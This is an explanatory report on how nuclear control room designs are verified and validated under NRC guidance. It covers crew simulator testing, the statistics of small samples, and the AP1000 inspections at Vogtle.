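| First design | Sounds when any one level falls below 20% | Shows all three levels to the nearest 5%, without trends |
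| Task support verification | Discrepancy: wrong condition | Discrepancies: too imprecise, and no trends |
| Rule in the style guide | Priority 1 alarms are red | Messages appear along the bottom edge |
| Design verification | Acceptable: the alarm is red | Discrepancy: messages appear at the top |

The lack of precision matters because the display would show 10% for any level between 7.5% and 12.5%. In one of the Halden runs, the level fell by 1.4 percentage points a minute. At that rate, the display would stay at 10% for about three and a half minutes, and the operator could not tell from it whether the level had passed 12%.

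For changes to an existing plant, the two checks also cover old controls that no longer work but remain on the panel, and temporary arrangements used during installation. If a digital system replaces an older one, the applicant looks at how operators used the old system, including in ways its designers never intended, and records a discrepancy if the new system doesn't support those uses.

### A design that passes and still fails

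Suppose the designers correct all the faults in the table, so that both items pass both checks. The alarm now goes off at the right condition and uses the right colour. The display shows the levels to 1%, includes the trends and has its messages in the right place.

The plant then loses all its feedwater, and thirty other red alarms appear within a few minutes. The operator who should be watching the levels is trying to restart a pump from another screen and would have to close that screen to see the levels. The new alarm moves down the list before anyone reads it, and the crew starts feed and bleed too late.

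Nothing was missing, and each item followed the rules. The failure came from the number of alarms, the workload and the need to change screens, all at once. A reviewer using the new section of NUREG-0700 might have asked for an overview display that always shows the levels. Even then, paper checks could not show whether a crew under pressure would notice them.

Paper checks are still worth making first because they can cover hundreds of displays with little effort and find a missing decimal place on one that a test crew might never need. The NRC prefers applicants to check first that the interface supports the operators' tasks, then that it follows the guidelines, and only then to test crews on the complete design.

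### Mismatches between interfaces and procedures in real events

*Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* looks for these problems in 59 official event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. Two analysts independently labelled each event as involving a procedure problem, an interface problem or both. A procedure problem could be a faulty procedure or a failure to follow a good one. The analysts' initial agreement was high (kappa 0.82 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled eight disagreements by discussion.

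| | Procedure problem | No procedure problem | Share with a procedure problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interface problem** | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| **No interface problem** | 27 | 10 | 73% |

The share of events with a procedure problem was 73% without interface problems and 86% with them, a relative increase of less than a fifth. The odds ratio is 2.35, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 9.68 (p = 0.24), so the data are also consistent with no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they conclude that interface problems more than double the likelihood of a procedural deviation.

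The labelling could also have produced some of the difference. The analysts counted an interface problem only if the report gave evidence that it had influenced what someone perceived, decided or did. A confusing screen that caused no mistake would probably not have led to a report.

Other claims in the paper are weaker than they appear. The abstract states that 42.6% of all events involved interface deficiencies, but that figure is for the less serious of the two classes of event. The share for all 59 events is 37%. The paper reports 47 events in the less serious class, but its yearly counts for that class add up to 50. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to predict which events involved a procedure problem. The model was right 68% of the time, while always predicting a procedure problem would have been right 78% of the time.

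The interface problems included nine with layout, six with labelling, five with ambiguous symbols or status indications, and five mismatches between the interface or equipment and the procedures or drawings. Some events had more than one of these problems. All five mismatches occurred in events that also had a procedure problem, and the researchers treat this as the strongest link. But procedure problems were so common in the reports that all five mismatches would coincide with one by chance about 29% of the time.

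In the simulator experiment with six graduate students, the researchers deliberately included confusing names and scattered readings in the tasks, and six of the 22 errors were confusions of this kind. The experiment cannot show how many errors these features caused, because the researchers did not run the same tasks on a clearer interface.

The study is more useful as a collection of cases. In one event, a procedure referred to equipment by an outdated designation, and the operator had to search among cabinets that looked alike. An applicant could find such an error by walking through the procedure in the plant, as long as it did so again after changing the equipment.

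In another event, an operator thought the symbol "O" on an isolation valve meant closed, when it meant open. Task support verification would have passed the symbol because the indication was present, and design verification would have passed it too if the style guide defined "O" as open. If the designers had asked a few operators what the symbol meant before putting it in the style guide, they might have discovered the ambiguity.

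## Testing crews on the complete design

Integrated system validation (ISV) begins after the applicant has resolved every significant discrepancy found in the checks on paper. Crews run the complete design in a simulator, and the applicant measures whether they keep the plant safe and finish their tasks in time. This should reveal problems that arise only in combination, such as an alarm that nobody notices among thirty others.

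The plan for these tests must set out each scenario in as much detail as a test plan, with its measures and pass marks. The NRC does not accept a plan that leaves the detailed method to be worked out later. The people who run the tests may work for the same organisation as the designers but must never have been on the design team.

### From a few crews to a real plant

According to O'Hara and colleagues, Revision 3 of NUREG-0711 simplified the guidance on scenarios and performance measures. The reasoning behind the criteria is easier to find in an older report, *Integrated System Validation* (1997), by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues. It starts from the fact that an applicant cannot cause accidents in a working reactor to see how its operators cope, so the applicant has to watch a few crews in a simulator and infer how other crews will perform in the real plant, often in situations that no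 test included. No series of tests can prove that a design will always work. At best, the tests have "failed to invalidate the design", which is much stronger evidence for the design if the tests were hard.

The applicant can err by accepting a design that crews will perform badly with, or by rejecting one they would perform well with. O'Hara and colleagues advise assuming that performance is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. If the applicant assumed the opposite, a small or careless test would favour the design, because weak data seldom prove that anything is wrong.

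The inference from the tests to the plant depends on four questions, each with its own threats:

| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Does the test represent the real system? | The plant model or the interface is inaccurate. Engineers stand in for operators, or only senior operators take part. The operator population changes after the tests. The scenarios omit difficult conditions or oversimplify them. |
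| Do the measures represent safe performance? | They cover only the plant or only the operators. A single reading stands in for something that varies. The method of measurement changes between runs, or is unreliable. The pass mark comes from a faulty analysis. Measuring changes what the crew does. |
| Did the test itself affect the result? | The instructions are vague. Testers expect success, and crews try to please them. A simulator lacks real consequences. Crews learn or tire as the tests go on. Weak crews get only the easy scenarios. One scenario gives clues to the next. |
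| Do the data support the conclusion? | The margin is too narrow, there are too few crews, or the results vary for reasons unrelated to the design. |

One serious weakness can undermine the whole conclusion. If the simulator is inaccurate, for example, twelve flawless runs provide little evidence about the plant, and adding more crews would not help.

### Choosing the conditions

A plant can get into far more situations than anyone can test, so the applicant selects a sample that varies in three ways:

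- **Plant conditions.** The sample includes normal operations such as start-up, failures of instruments, automation and displays, and a range of disturbances and accidents. It also includes some events more severe than those the plant must be designed to withstand, if the risk analysis ranks them as significant.
- **Tasks.** The sample covers every important human action and every task that caused trouble at earlier plants. Crews also monitor automatic systems, start safety systems by hand and work with people outside the control room.
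- **Difficult circumstances.** Crews face high workload, sudden changes in workload and, as far as possible, fatigue, noise and poor lighting. The applicant also sets up situations that are likely to cause errors, to find out whether crews notice and recover.

One scenario can combine many of these features. Some scenarios must involve tasks that the procedures do not fully cover. The NRC's example is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have failed. The main sign of the rupture is missing and the remaining signs could have other causes, so the crew has to reason from its knowledge of the plant. Half the Halden crews were too late in a scenario of this kind.

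Under the criteria, applicants should not rely too heavily on scenarios that can only end well, are simple to run on a simulator, or follow a textbook accident, though these easier tests may be tempting. O'Hara and colleagues add that designers plan for single failures, but in practice several often occur together. The applicant could conclude little about how crews would handle other events if the sample contained only textbook accidents.

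### The simulator and the crews

The simulator has to reproduce the control room's appearance, behaviour, lighting and noise. The model behind the screens must match the plant, including any delay before information reaches the crew. The simulator also needs the displays and controls that no scenario uses, because finding one screen among hundreds may take longer than finding it among the ten relevant ones. Processing all the plant's data can also slow the displays.

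An applicant can meet these criteria with a simulator that complies with the American Nuclear Society's standard for operator training. The applicant must confirm that the simulator meets the criteria before the tests begin. For an important action at a complicated panel elsewhere in the plant, it should consider building a simulator or mock-up of that panel too. It can use analysis to estimate how long simpler actions take, including delays such as putting on protective clothing.

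The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and should vary in experience, qualifications and age as future crews will. The applicant considers the smallest, normal and largest crews. It avoids members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they are good. O'Hara and colleagues cite a warning that experienced and motivated operators "tend to perform well with almost any reasonable system". Such a crew could succeed despite design faults that would cause an average crew to fail.

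These criteria are hard to meet for a new reactor, because nobody has operated it. NuScale's 2019 staffing trial, for example, reused people from earlier tests because new participants would have needed the same long training. The applicant trains all participants until their performance is stable, and checks this before the trials. Otherwise the results would partly measure how fast they were learning. Participants must not practice the test scenarios during training.

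### Measures and pass marks

The most important result is whether the plant stays within its limits. But skilled operators can compensate for a bad design, and a crew that succeeds with nothing in reserve may fail under slightly worse conditions. The applicant therefore measures performance at several levels:

- the state of the plant, such as temperatures and pressures
- the crew's primary tasks, such as diagnosing a fault and responding to it, including steps left out and wrong actions taken
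- secondary tasks, such as finding and arranging screens
- situation awareness and workload
- physical matters that only the complete control room can reveal, such as whether an operator can read one display while working a control at another

The applicant labels each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the tests have validated the design, and the applicant must resolve any failure on one before the design can be accepted. Diagnostic measures help explain the result. For example, a crew that starts feed and bleed with one minute to spare passes, but its screen-search times and workload scores may show why the margin was so small. A reviewer should look closely at how the applicant assigned these labels, since calling most measures diagnostic would make it easier for the design to pass.

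Every measure also needs a criterion for acceptable performance. NUREG-0711 recognises four bases for one:

| Basis | What the applicant compares the result with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A number from engineering analysis, such as 30 minutes to start feed and bleed | The analysis may be wrong |
| Benchmark | Performance with one existing system that is already acceptable | The applicant must test that system under equivalent conditions |
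| Norm | Results from many earlier systems | Enough comparable results must exist |
| Expert judgement | A level set by specialists in the subject | Specialists may disagree, or favour the design |

A requirement usually makes the best pass mark because it comes from an analysis of what the plant needs. No similar analysis sets a limit on mental effort, so the pass mark for workload needs one of the other bases. The aerospace industry has used questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index in so many design evaluations that it has norms for the scores. O'Hara and colleagues suggest that the nuclear industry might have to develop its norms collectively, because a single designer could not do all the work.

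### One scenario from start to finish

This illustrative scenario again involves feed and bleed in a plant with three steam generators. The applicant includes it because starting feed and bleed is an important human action, and because faulty level readings delayed most of the Halden crews. The new design flags a stuck reading and provides a backup measurement from a different sensor. The scenario tests whether a busy crew notices the flag and uses the backup.

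The reactor is at full power at three in the morning, with the smallest permitted crew. One of the two backup feedwater pumps is out of service for maintenance. The testers give every crew the same written handover, which mentions the pump but none of the events that follow.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The crew takes over a quiet plant and begins a routine test |
| 15 | The main feedwater pumps stop, and the reactor shuts down automatically |
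| 17 | The remaining backup pump fails |
| 25 | The electricity grid's dispatcher telephones to ask about the lost output |
| 39 | The reading for steam generator A sticks at 16% |
| 41 | The reading for steam generator B sticks at 14% |
| 42 | The true levels in A and B fall below 12%, and the 30-minute limit begins |
| 45 | An operator in the plant telephones to report that the pump needs another hour of work |

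Testers play the dispatcher and the operator in the plant, using a script that covers the questions a crew is likely to ask. If the crew sends someone to read a level at a local panel, the script gives the correct value and the time needed to walk there. Without a script, a tester might give one crew a hint that the others didn't get.

The run ends ten minutes after the crew establishes feed and bleed, or at minute 72 if it has not done so. The 30-minute limit starts when the true levels recorded by the simulator meet the condition in the procedure, because the faulty readings never meet it.

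The applicant then sets the measures and criteria:

| Measure | Criterion | Basis | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature in the core | Within the limit in the safety analysis | Requirement | Pass/fail |
| Time from minute 42 until water is flowing and the relief valves are open | No more than 30 minutes | Requirement | Pass/fail |
| Time until someone identifies the faulty readings | No more than 10 minutes after the second reading sticks | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |
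| Time to find the backup level measurement | No longer than in the existing control room | Benchmark | Diagnostic |
| Answers about the state of the plant | At least 80% correct | Expert judgement | Diagnostic |
| Workload questionnaire | Within the usual range for similar evaluations | Norm | Diagnostic |

The time until someone identifies the faulty readings matters because the procedure also tells the crew to start feed and bleed if reactor pressure rises. A crew could respond to the pressure in time without realising that the level readings were wrong. It would rightly pass, but the run would provide no evidence that the flag on the display works.

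The timing of the questions also matters. If a tester asks at minute 43 for the level in steam generator A, the crew will look at that reading again and may notice the flag because of the question. Asking after the run avoids this, but the answers then depend on memory.

### Running the trials

The applicant first runs a pilot study with people who will not take part in the real tests. In this scenario, a pilot crew might find that the dispatcher's call comes when nobody is busy and so adds no pressure. The applicant can then move the call before the real tests begin.

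The next decision is which crew runs which scenarios, and in what order. Random assignment works well only with a large number of crews. With three or four, chance could easily give the weakest crew all the easy scenarios, and the applicant would never discover that it could not manage the hard ones. The applicant instead gives each crew a similar mix and varies the order. O'Hara and colleagues illustrate this with three crews and three scenarios:

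| Position | Crew 1 | Crew 2 | Crew 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Each scenario appears once in each position, so practice and fatigue do not always affect the same scenario. But two of the three crews run B directly after A, and no crew runs A directly after B. If A contains a clue to B, most crews will benefit from it. With six crews, the applicant could remove this imbalance by using all six possible orders.

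The expectations of testers and operators can also bias the results. A tester who hopes the design will pass may unintentionally give cues or judge a hesitant crew too kindly. Operators may want to please the testers, or try harder because someone is watching. O'Hara and colleagues recommend that, where possible, neither the crew nor the testers in contact with it know the details of the scenario. This is hard to arrange here because the tester on the telephone needs the script. The applicant also trains the testers to recognise these biases and to record every problem, including their own mistakes.

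Simulator tests will still differ from real operation, because crews expect something to go wrong and face no conflict between safety and production. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, an operator did not start feed and bleed although the procedures called for it. O'Hara and colleagues cite this as an example of conflicting goals, since feed and bleed would have released radioactive water into the containment building and required a long shutdown for cleaning. A crew in a simulator has much less reason to hesitate, so the scenario above may underestimate the time a real crew would take. The applicant must document such limitations and their possible effect on the conclusions.

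### Analysing the results

The applicant compares the results with the criteria and checks that related measures agree. If a questionnaire suggests that the crew understood the situation but observers judged that it did not, the applicant has to find out why. Someone other than the original analyst must check the calculations. O'Hara and colleagues note that people tend to recheck unfavourable results more carefully than favourable ones, which allows errors that favour the design to go unnoticed.

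A missed criterion can result from a problem with the test or with the design. If the simulator malfunctioned or the instructions confused the crew, the applicant corrects the test and repeats it. If the design is at fault, the cause may lie in the interface, the training, the staffing or the original division of work between people and automation. The applicant can use the conditions combined in each scenario to help locate the cause. If crews fail only in scenarios with faulty instruments, for example, the investigation can start there.

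The criteria also require a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real operation than in the tests. They do not specify the size of the margin or the number of crews to test. O'Hara and colleagues say that formal methods for choosing the number of crews are unlikely to apply to validation, and leave the choice to judgement. More crews are needed if the plant's safety depends heavily on what operators do, or if operators differ widely in experience and training.

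### How much a run of successes proves

The number of crews tested limits how high a success rate the test can establish. If each crew has a probability *p* of succeeding in a scenario, and the crews' results are independent, the probability that all *n* succeed is *p*ⁿ. When all *n* do succeed, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05, which is 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were lower, all *n* crews would succeed less than 5% of the time.

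| Successful runs, with no failures | Lower bound on the success rate | Failure rate that the results cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 12 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

Even if all twelve crews in a test succeed, the result is still consistent with a failure rate of one crew in five. In a test of eight crews, a single failure reduces the lower bound on the success rate from 0.69 to 0.53.

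An applicant who counts scenarios as well as crews gets a higher bound, but only for the average over the scenarios. If eight crews each pass four scenarios, the formula gives 0.91 for the 32 successes, while the bound for each scenario separately is still 0.69. The 0.91 is also too high because the runs are not independent, since a strong crew will tend to do well in all four scenarios. If the correlation between a crew's results is 0.3, a standard adjustment reduces the 32 runs to the equivalent of about 17, and the bound to about 0.84.

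Confirming an error probability of 0.001 in this way would take 2,995 successful runs. At one hour each, they would occupy a simulator for eight hours a day for more than a year, and each run would need a crew that had not seen the scenario before. A smaller test can hardly distinguish good designs from much worse ones. Twelve crews would all succeed 99% of the time if the true error probability were 0.001, and 89% of the time if it were 0.01.

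NUREG-0711 requires applicants to validate the risk analysis's assumptions about important human actions before the analysts finalise their numbers. A test can check the assumptions behind a probability even though it cannot confirm the probability itself. Suppose the analysts assumed that crews would recognise the need for feed and bleed from the level display. If several crews in the test rely on reactor pressure instead, the analysts have described the task wrongly and need to redo their estimate.

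### What a small test can find

Small tests are much better at finding serious faults. The table shows the chance that at least one crew fails, for different true failure rates:

| True failure rate | 3 crews | 8 crews | 12 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 20% | 49% | 83% | 93% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% | 72% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

A test with eight crews would almost certainly expose a design flaw that makes half of crews fail, but would usually miss one that makes 1 in 100 fail. This is a strong argument for hard scenarios. If an applicant's design had the weakness that faulty level readings exposed at Halden, eight crews tested with normal readings would probably all succeed, while testing eight with faulty readings would almost certainly reveal the weakness.

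Measured times also contain more information than passes and failures. Suppose eight crews start feed and bleed after 12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18, 21 and 24 minutes, against the limit of 30. Counting passes gives eight out of eight and a lower bound of 0.69. The average is 16.88 minutes and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 4.09. If the times follow a normal distribution, an upper limit for at least 95% of crews, with 95% confidence, is the average plus 3.19 standard deviations:

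16.88 + 3.19 × 4.09 = 29.9 minutes

On this assumption, eight crews support a claim that would take 59 crews if the applicant used only pass or fail results. But a few crews often take much longer than the rest, as some did at Halden. If the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution instead, which allows for more very slow crews, the same data give a limit of 35 minutes and the claim fails. Eight measurements are too few to show which assumption is right. An applicant that relies on such a calculation should choose and justify its assumption before the tests, and report how much the result depends on it.

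The applicant can also cite agreement between different measures. If eight crews finish early, find the right screens quickly, explain correctly what happened and report moderate workload, the evidence is stronger than eight passes alone, but it still does not establish a probability of 0.001. O'Hara and colleagues treat validation as one part of a safety case that also depends on the design team's qualifications, the earlier analyses and the checks on paper, because each has different weaknesses.

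### Validation in stages and comparison with an existing control room

Testing only at the end of a project reveals serious faults when they are most expensive to correct. A working group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has supported validation in stages, in which tests at several points in the design contribute evidence to the final conclusion. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes a guide to validation at nuclear facilities, IEEE 2411.

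NUREG-0711 also calls for testing throughout the design process, but it calls the earlier work "tests and evaluations" and reserves the term "validation" for tests of the final design. If eight crews succeed at each of four stages, the applicant can count them as 32 crews only if later changes affected nothing relevant to the scenario, and early tests are meant to prompt changes. Each stage also leaves fewer people available for the final tests, because under the criteria, applicants should avoid using participants from earlier evaluations. Testing in stages therefore mainly helps applicants find faults sooner. It adds to the final evidence where the applicant can show that a part of the design, such as the alarm system, did not change afterwards.

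Another approach applies the benchmark basis to a whole control room by running the same scenarios in the new room and in an existing one whose performance is already acceptable. This is useful for workload and situation awareness, because engineering analysis doesn't set limits for them. It also makes some simulator weaknesses less important. For example, if crews in both rooms expect something to go wrong, their alertness should affect both results in a similar way.

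If the comparison depends on counting failures, it still needs more crews than most applicants could assemble. An applicant would need about 200 crews in each room to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing times would take far fewer crews. If the times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, about 17 crews in each room would be enough to detect an average difference of 4 minutes. Using the same crews in both rooms could reduce the number further, but operators who have spent years with the old interface would have an advantage with it until they had mastered the new one.

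A benchmark taken from an existing control room can also carry over that room's weaknesses. An applicant could match the room's performance in a loss of feedwater and reproduce its crews' difficulty with faulty level readings. A reactor with new safety systems may have no close equivalent, since its crews perform different actions and have different amounts of time. The applicant can still compare individual features, such as how quickly operators find a display, but has to derive the pass marks for important human actions from its own safety analysis.

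## Resolving discrepancies and watching performance after start-up

After the checks on paper and the crew tests, the applicant has a list of human engineering discrepancies, which may range from an inconsistent label to a crew that started feed and bleed too late. The applicant must decide which to correct, show that the corrections work, and confirm that the finished control room matches the one it tested. After start-up, the plant's owner keeps checking that crews perform acceptably.

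### Deciding what to correct

The NRC lets an applicant leave a discrepancy alone if it is acceptable in the context of the complete design. The applicant can support that judgement with recent research, current practice, a trade-off study or an engineering evaluation, and must document its reasons. Its freedom to do so depends on what the discrepancy could cause. The examples here are illustrative:

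| Possible effect | Example | What the NRC expects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin falls below an acceptable level | A crew misses the 30-minute limit for feed and bleed, which is a pass/fail criterion | Correction |
| Less severe effect on safety | The backup level measurement is slow to find | Correction, unless the applicant justifies leaving it |
| Effect on plant performance, equipment or staff efficiency | A screen used only for generating power breaks a guideline | Correction, unless the evaluation found it acceptable as it is |

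The applicant also has to consider discrepancies together. In the earlier illustrative calculation, feed and bleed took 17 minutes, and an allowance of 10 brought the total to 27 of the 30 available. Suppose tests of the task show that a hard-to-find screen adds 1.5 minutes, an unclear valve label adds 1, and an awkward procedure menu adds 1. The applicant might justify leaving any one of these problems alone, because the total would stay below 29 minutes, but all three together would bring it to 30.5.

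Several similar discrepancies may have a common cause, such as designers not following the style guide. Corrections can also interfere with each other. A new alarm may solve one problem and a new message window another, but the operator then has two more things to watch. The applicant therefore coordinates the solutions for each plant system.

To test a correction, the applicant generally repeats the method that found the problem. For example, it checks a corrected colour against the style guide again, or runs another crew trial if a crew failed the earlier one. It also confirms that the correction hasn't created a new discrepancy. If many corrections have changed one part of the interface, crews may need to test the final version even if each correction passes its own check.

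A successful retest with few crews can be misleading. If a fault made half of all crews fail and the correction did nothing, two new crews would still both pass 25% of the time. A reviewer should therefore ask what caused the original failure and how the change removes that cause.

### The AP1000 from certification to the first crew tests

Vogtle units 3 and 4, in Georgia, use Westinghouse's AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor with passive safety systems. Westinghouse's application for certification described a process for the human factors work and some preliminary products. The NRC staff asked 50 questions about human factors, most of them for clarification. The NRC also reviewed five of Westinghouse's human factors plans as part of the certification. In 2011 the NRC certified the version of the design used at Vogtle, before any crew had validated the control room.

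The plans continued to change. In 2013 Vogtle's owner asked the NRC to approve revisions to the validation plan and to the process for resolving discrepancies. The owner of V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina where two more AP1000s were under construction, asked to amend all five plans.

Four crews from the two sites then ran the validation scenarios over four months. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report Number 99900404/2015-201* (2016) describes these tests and the earlier paper checks, which had found few discrepancies relative to the large number of displays and controls they covered.

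The inspectors found no violations, but they did find weaknesses that could have affected the results:

- Westinghouse had described some simulator problems as very infrequent, although its own records showed that they were common. It could therefore have wrongly postponed fixing them until after the tests.
- The simulator simplified some of the plant's behaviour. For example, it did not model how heat inside the containment building would affect certain level instruments.
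- In a pilot run, Westinghouse's observers stayed outside the operators' area to avoid intruding, and watched partly through binoculars. They seemed to concentrate on how well the operators performed, when their job was to assess the interface.

Westinghouse corrected its description of the simulator problems, opened reviews of the modelling issues and evaluated the observers' training. The inspectors had no significant concerns about the observers in the validation tests themselves.

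### What the crews found and what Westinghouse changed

Five scenarios, including a plant start-up, failed their pass/fail criteria in at least one trial, according to NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report Number 99900404/2016-206* (2016). Westinghouse still concluded in its report that operators could perform all the required operations, but noted that the list of discrepancies contained exceptions. The inspectors agreed that Westinghouse had carried out the tests according to its plan, but they did not accept its conclusion as proof and kept open the licence condition (one of the plant's ITAAC) that required the results to show that operators could run the plant.

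Westinghouse gave each discrepancy a priority from 1 to 3. None of the three NRC inspection reports on this work gives the total number of discrepancies or the number at each priority. The inspectors examined discrepancies in five systems (alarms, feedwater control, rod control, the backup actuation system and passive core cooling) because each had many discrepancies, had consistently given test crews difficulty, or both.

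Westinghouse planned changes for every Priority 1 discrepancy. For the alarm system, however, it had not yet decided on the specific changes in October 2016, a year after it first reported the test results. It left some Priority 2 and 3 discrepancies uncorrected, for one of four reasons:

- The problem occurred only once in the tests and was not repeatable.
- It had no significant consequences for safety, performance or efficiency.
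- Further analysis showed that it was not a valid discrepancy.
- The proposed change was an optional improvement.

The inspectors found these reasons acceptable, but the first is weak by itself. If a difficulty affects one crew in ten and four crews each run the scenario once, there is a 34% chance that at least one crew will have it, and in 85% of those cases only one crew will. A real but uncommon problem that appears in so few runs will therefore usually appear only once. The second reason is stronger, provided the same difficulty would also be harmless in other scenarios.

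Westinghouse's plan called for analyzing the combined effects of Priority 1 and 2 discrepancies, but the company also analyzed Priority 3 discrepancies and showed how minor problems contributed to more general ones. The inspectors praised this work but noticed that Westinghouse had not entered the general problems in its tracking system.

The retest took place in early 2018, as described in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report Number 99900404/2017-202* (2018). Westinghouse had changed the rod control interface and how the alarm system set priorities. The retest included scenarios that had failed before, such as reactor start-up and manually opening the valves that lower the reactor's pressure. It also covered important human actions that earlier crews had completed too late. The retest crews were new to the tests and had received training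 on the design changes.

Inspectors watched two crews complete a total of five trials, and the crews met every pass/fail and diagnostic criterion. The inspectors also reviewed 18 bench tests of changes that a full scenario would not readily show. In each test, an operator tried the changed feature with a human factors specialist and an independent checker present. The inspectors then examined a sample of 30 issues from the original tests and found none for which Westinghouse had chosen a solution that wasn't cautious enough.

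The NRC concluded that the crews had passed every retest trial and that Westinghouse could close all the Priority 1 discrepancies. These results are good evidence that the changes removed the most serious difficulties, because the retest repeated the failed scenarios with new crews and the bench tests examined individual changes. They are weaker evidence about rare failures. The NRC's report omits the total number of retest trials, so an outside reader cannot calculate which failure rates the results rule out.

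### Approving a method before its results exist

One objection to this process is that the NRC approves too much too early. A sound method can still produce a poor control room, and by the time the results are available, rejecting the design is much more expensive. When the AP1000 crews failed their scenarios, the NRC had already certified the reactor, and four units were under construction.

Later inspections may also leave errors in an approved plan unchallenged. The stated aim of NRC's *Inspection of Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation ITAAC* is to confirm that the licence holder followed the approved plans. Under NRC's *Inspection of Human Engineering Discrepancy (HED) Resolution Verification* (2013), inspectors check whether the licence holder has justified discrepancies according to its approved plan. If the plan contains easy scenarios or loose grounds for justifying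 discrepancies, an inspector could find full compliance and still miss a bad design.

The NRC answers part of this objection in its guidance. A validation plan has to be so specific that the staff approve much more than a promise to test, and ITAAC bind the applicant to produce the results. Fixing the pass marks in advance also prevents the applicant from lowering them after seeing how the crews performed.

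The AP1000 case partly supports the NRC's position. The NRC had approved the plans but did not automatically accept the results, and Westinghouse had to change the design and test it again. But that outcome depended on how the NRC had written the acceptance criteria. Westinghouse met one criterion by carrying out the scenarios as planned and recording the problems, even though some crews had failed. Only a separate criterion required it to show that operators could start up the plant, shut it down and handle specified accidents. Without that second criterion, the inspectors would have had much less power to insist on a successful retest.

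The objection about timing still holds, because earlier tests might have revealed the problems with alarms and rod control while the design was easier to change. An applicant can reduce the risk of finding such problems late by testing prototypes before certification, and a reviewer can ask for those results wherever the design depends on an unfamiliar interface.

### Checking the finished control room

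A simulator can differ from the real plant, and builders can depart from the design. In the design implementation element, the applicant therefore compares the finished interface, procedures and training materials with the design it verified and validated. It corrects or justifies any difference, confirms that it has resolved every human factors issue in the tracking system, and describes how the programme dealt with each important human action. It also tests anything the earlier checks did not cover, such as a display for equipment used only at that site.

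At Vogtle, the NRC allowed Westinghouse to leave a few items for this stage, mainly environmental conditions, available space, equipment tuning, and the time needed for important actions outside the control room. Postponing these makes sense because a simulator cannot show how long someone takes to reach a valve in the actual building. But if the walk takes longer than the analysts assumed, the owner can do little except change the procedure or the staffing.

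Vogtle unit 3 began commercial operation in 2023 and unit 4 in 2024. The three inspection reports end in 2018, so they provide no evidence of how crews have performed in the finished control rooms.

### Modernising an existing control room

A plant that already operates can replace its interface in several ways, each of which creates different problems for the crew. The NRC compares five:

| Approach | Advantage | Main risk | Precaution |
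|---|---|---|---|
| Many small changes | Little disruption | Interfaces become inconsistent, and training may be neglected | Apply the same design rules to every change |
| One large change during a single shutdown | No temporary arrangements | Operators must adapt to a very different way of working | Train everyone before restarting |
| Large changes over several shutdowns | Operators can learn on less critical systems first | One task may require both old and new controls | Analyse each temporary arrangement |
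| Old and new equipment both working | The old interface is a backup | The two may show different values or send conflicting commands | Install a switch that selects which one has control |
| New equipment installed but not yet working | Operators can become familiar with it | Someone may try to use it | Mark it clearly as not working |

Spreading a control room change over three shutdowns creates two temporary control rooms, and crews may work in each for a whole refuelling cycle. For each one, the applicant repeats the task analysis, updates the human reliability analysis, and provides procedures and training. If the affected tasks are important enough to plant risk, crews also have to validate the temporary arrangement. Making the whole change at once avoids this work, but operators' old habits may lead them to the wrong control, so the applicant watches for such errors during start-up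 and early operation.

Keeping the old equipment as a backup also creates a risk. The NRC notes that people under stress often prefer the interface they know. In an emergency, one operator might return to the old panel while another uses the new screens, and they could disagree about the state of the plant.

### Watching whether the conclusions still hold

Crews change, skills fade and engineers modify equipment, so a validation result can go out of date. The last element, human performance monitoring, is a programme for detecting this. It begins when the owner first loads fuel and continues for the life of the plant. The applicant submits a plan but no results summary report, because NRC inspectors examine the programme during normal operation.

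Owners can use their existing training and corrective action programmes to follow performance, with closer attention to the actions that matter most to safety. The NRC doesn't expect them to repeat the full validation periodically. For accidents, owners rely on simulator exercises or the nearest available evidence. When performance declines, they determine the cause, check whether the problem could affect other crews or systems, and act to prevent a recurrence.

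Gradual decline is hard to detect with so few crews. The eight crews in the earlier timing example took an average of 16.9 minutes to start feed and bleed, with a standard deviation of 4.1. If eight crews repeated the scenario some years later with the same spread, their average would have to rise by about 4.4 minutes, to more than 21, before the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. All eight could still finish within the 30-minute limit, and a programme that recorded only passes and failures would then show no change.

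The training schedule also limits how soon the owner can notice a decline in performance. At the plant in the Halden study, for example, feedwater exercises were six years apart, so a crew's performance could decline soon after one exercise and the owner might not notice until the next. A reviewer should compare the list of important human actions with the training schedule and ask for extra exercises wherever the interval is too long.

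## Deciding how much review a plant needs

A review of all twelve elements makes sense for a new plant whose crew has a lot to do in an accident. It would be excessive for an existing plant that moves one control, and much of it may not fit a reactor that has no control room. The NRC has guidance for adjusting the review in each of these cases.

### Changes to operating plants

Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan covers new plants, changes to existing control rooms, and changes to what operators must do. Reviewers can look at fewer elements, or look at them in less depth, when less is at stake. According to the NRC, risk importance, safety significance and uncertainty guide a narrower review under chapter 18 and NUREG-0711. Safety significance includes matters that a risk model may not capture, such as defence in depth. Uncertainty is greatest for features that are new or only partly designed.

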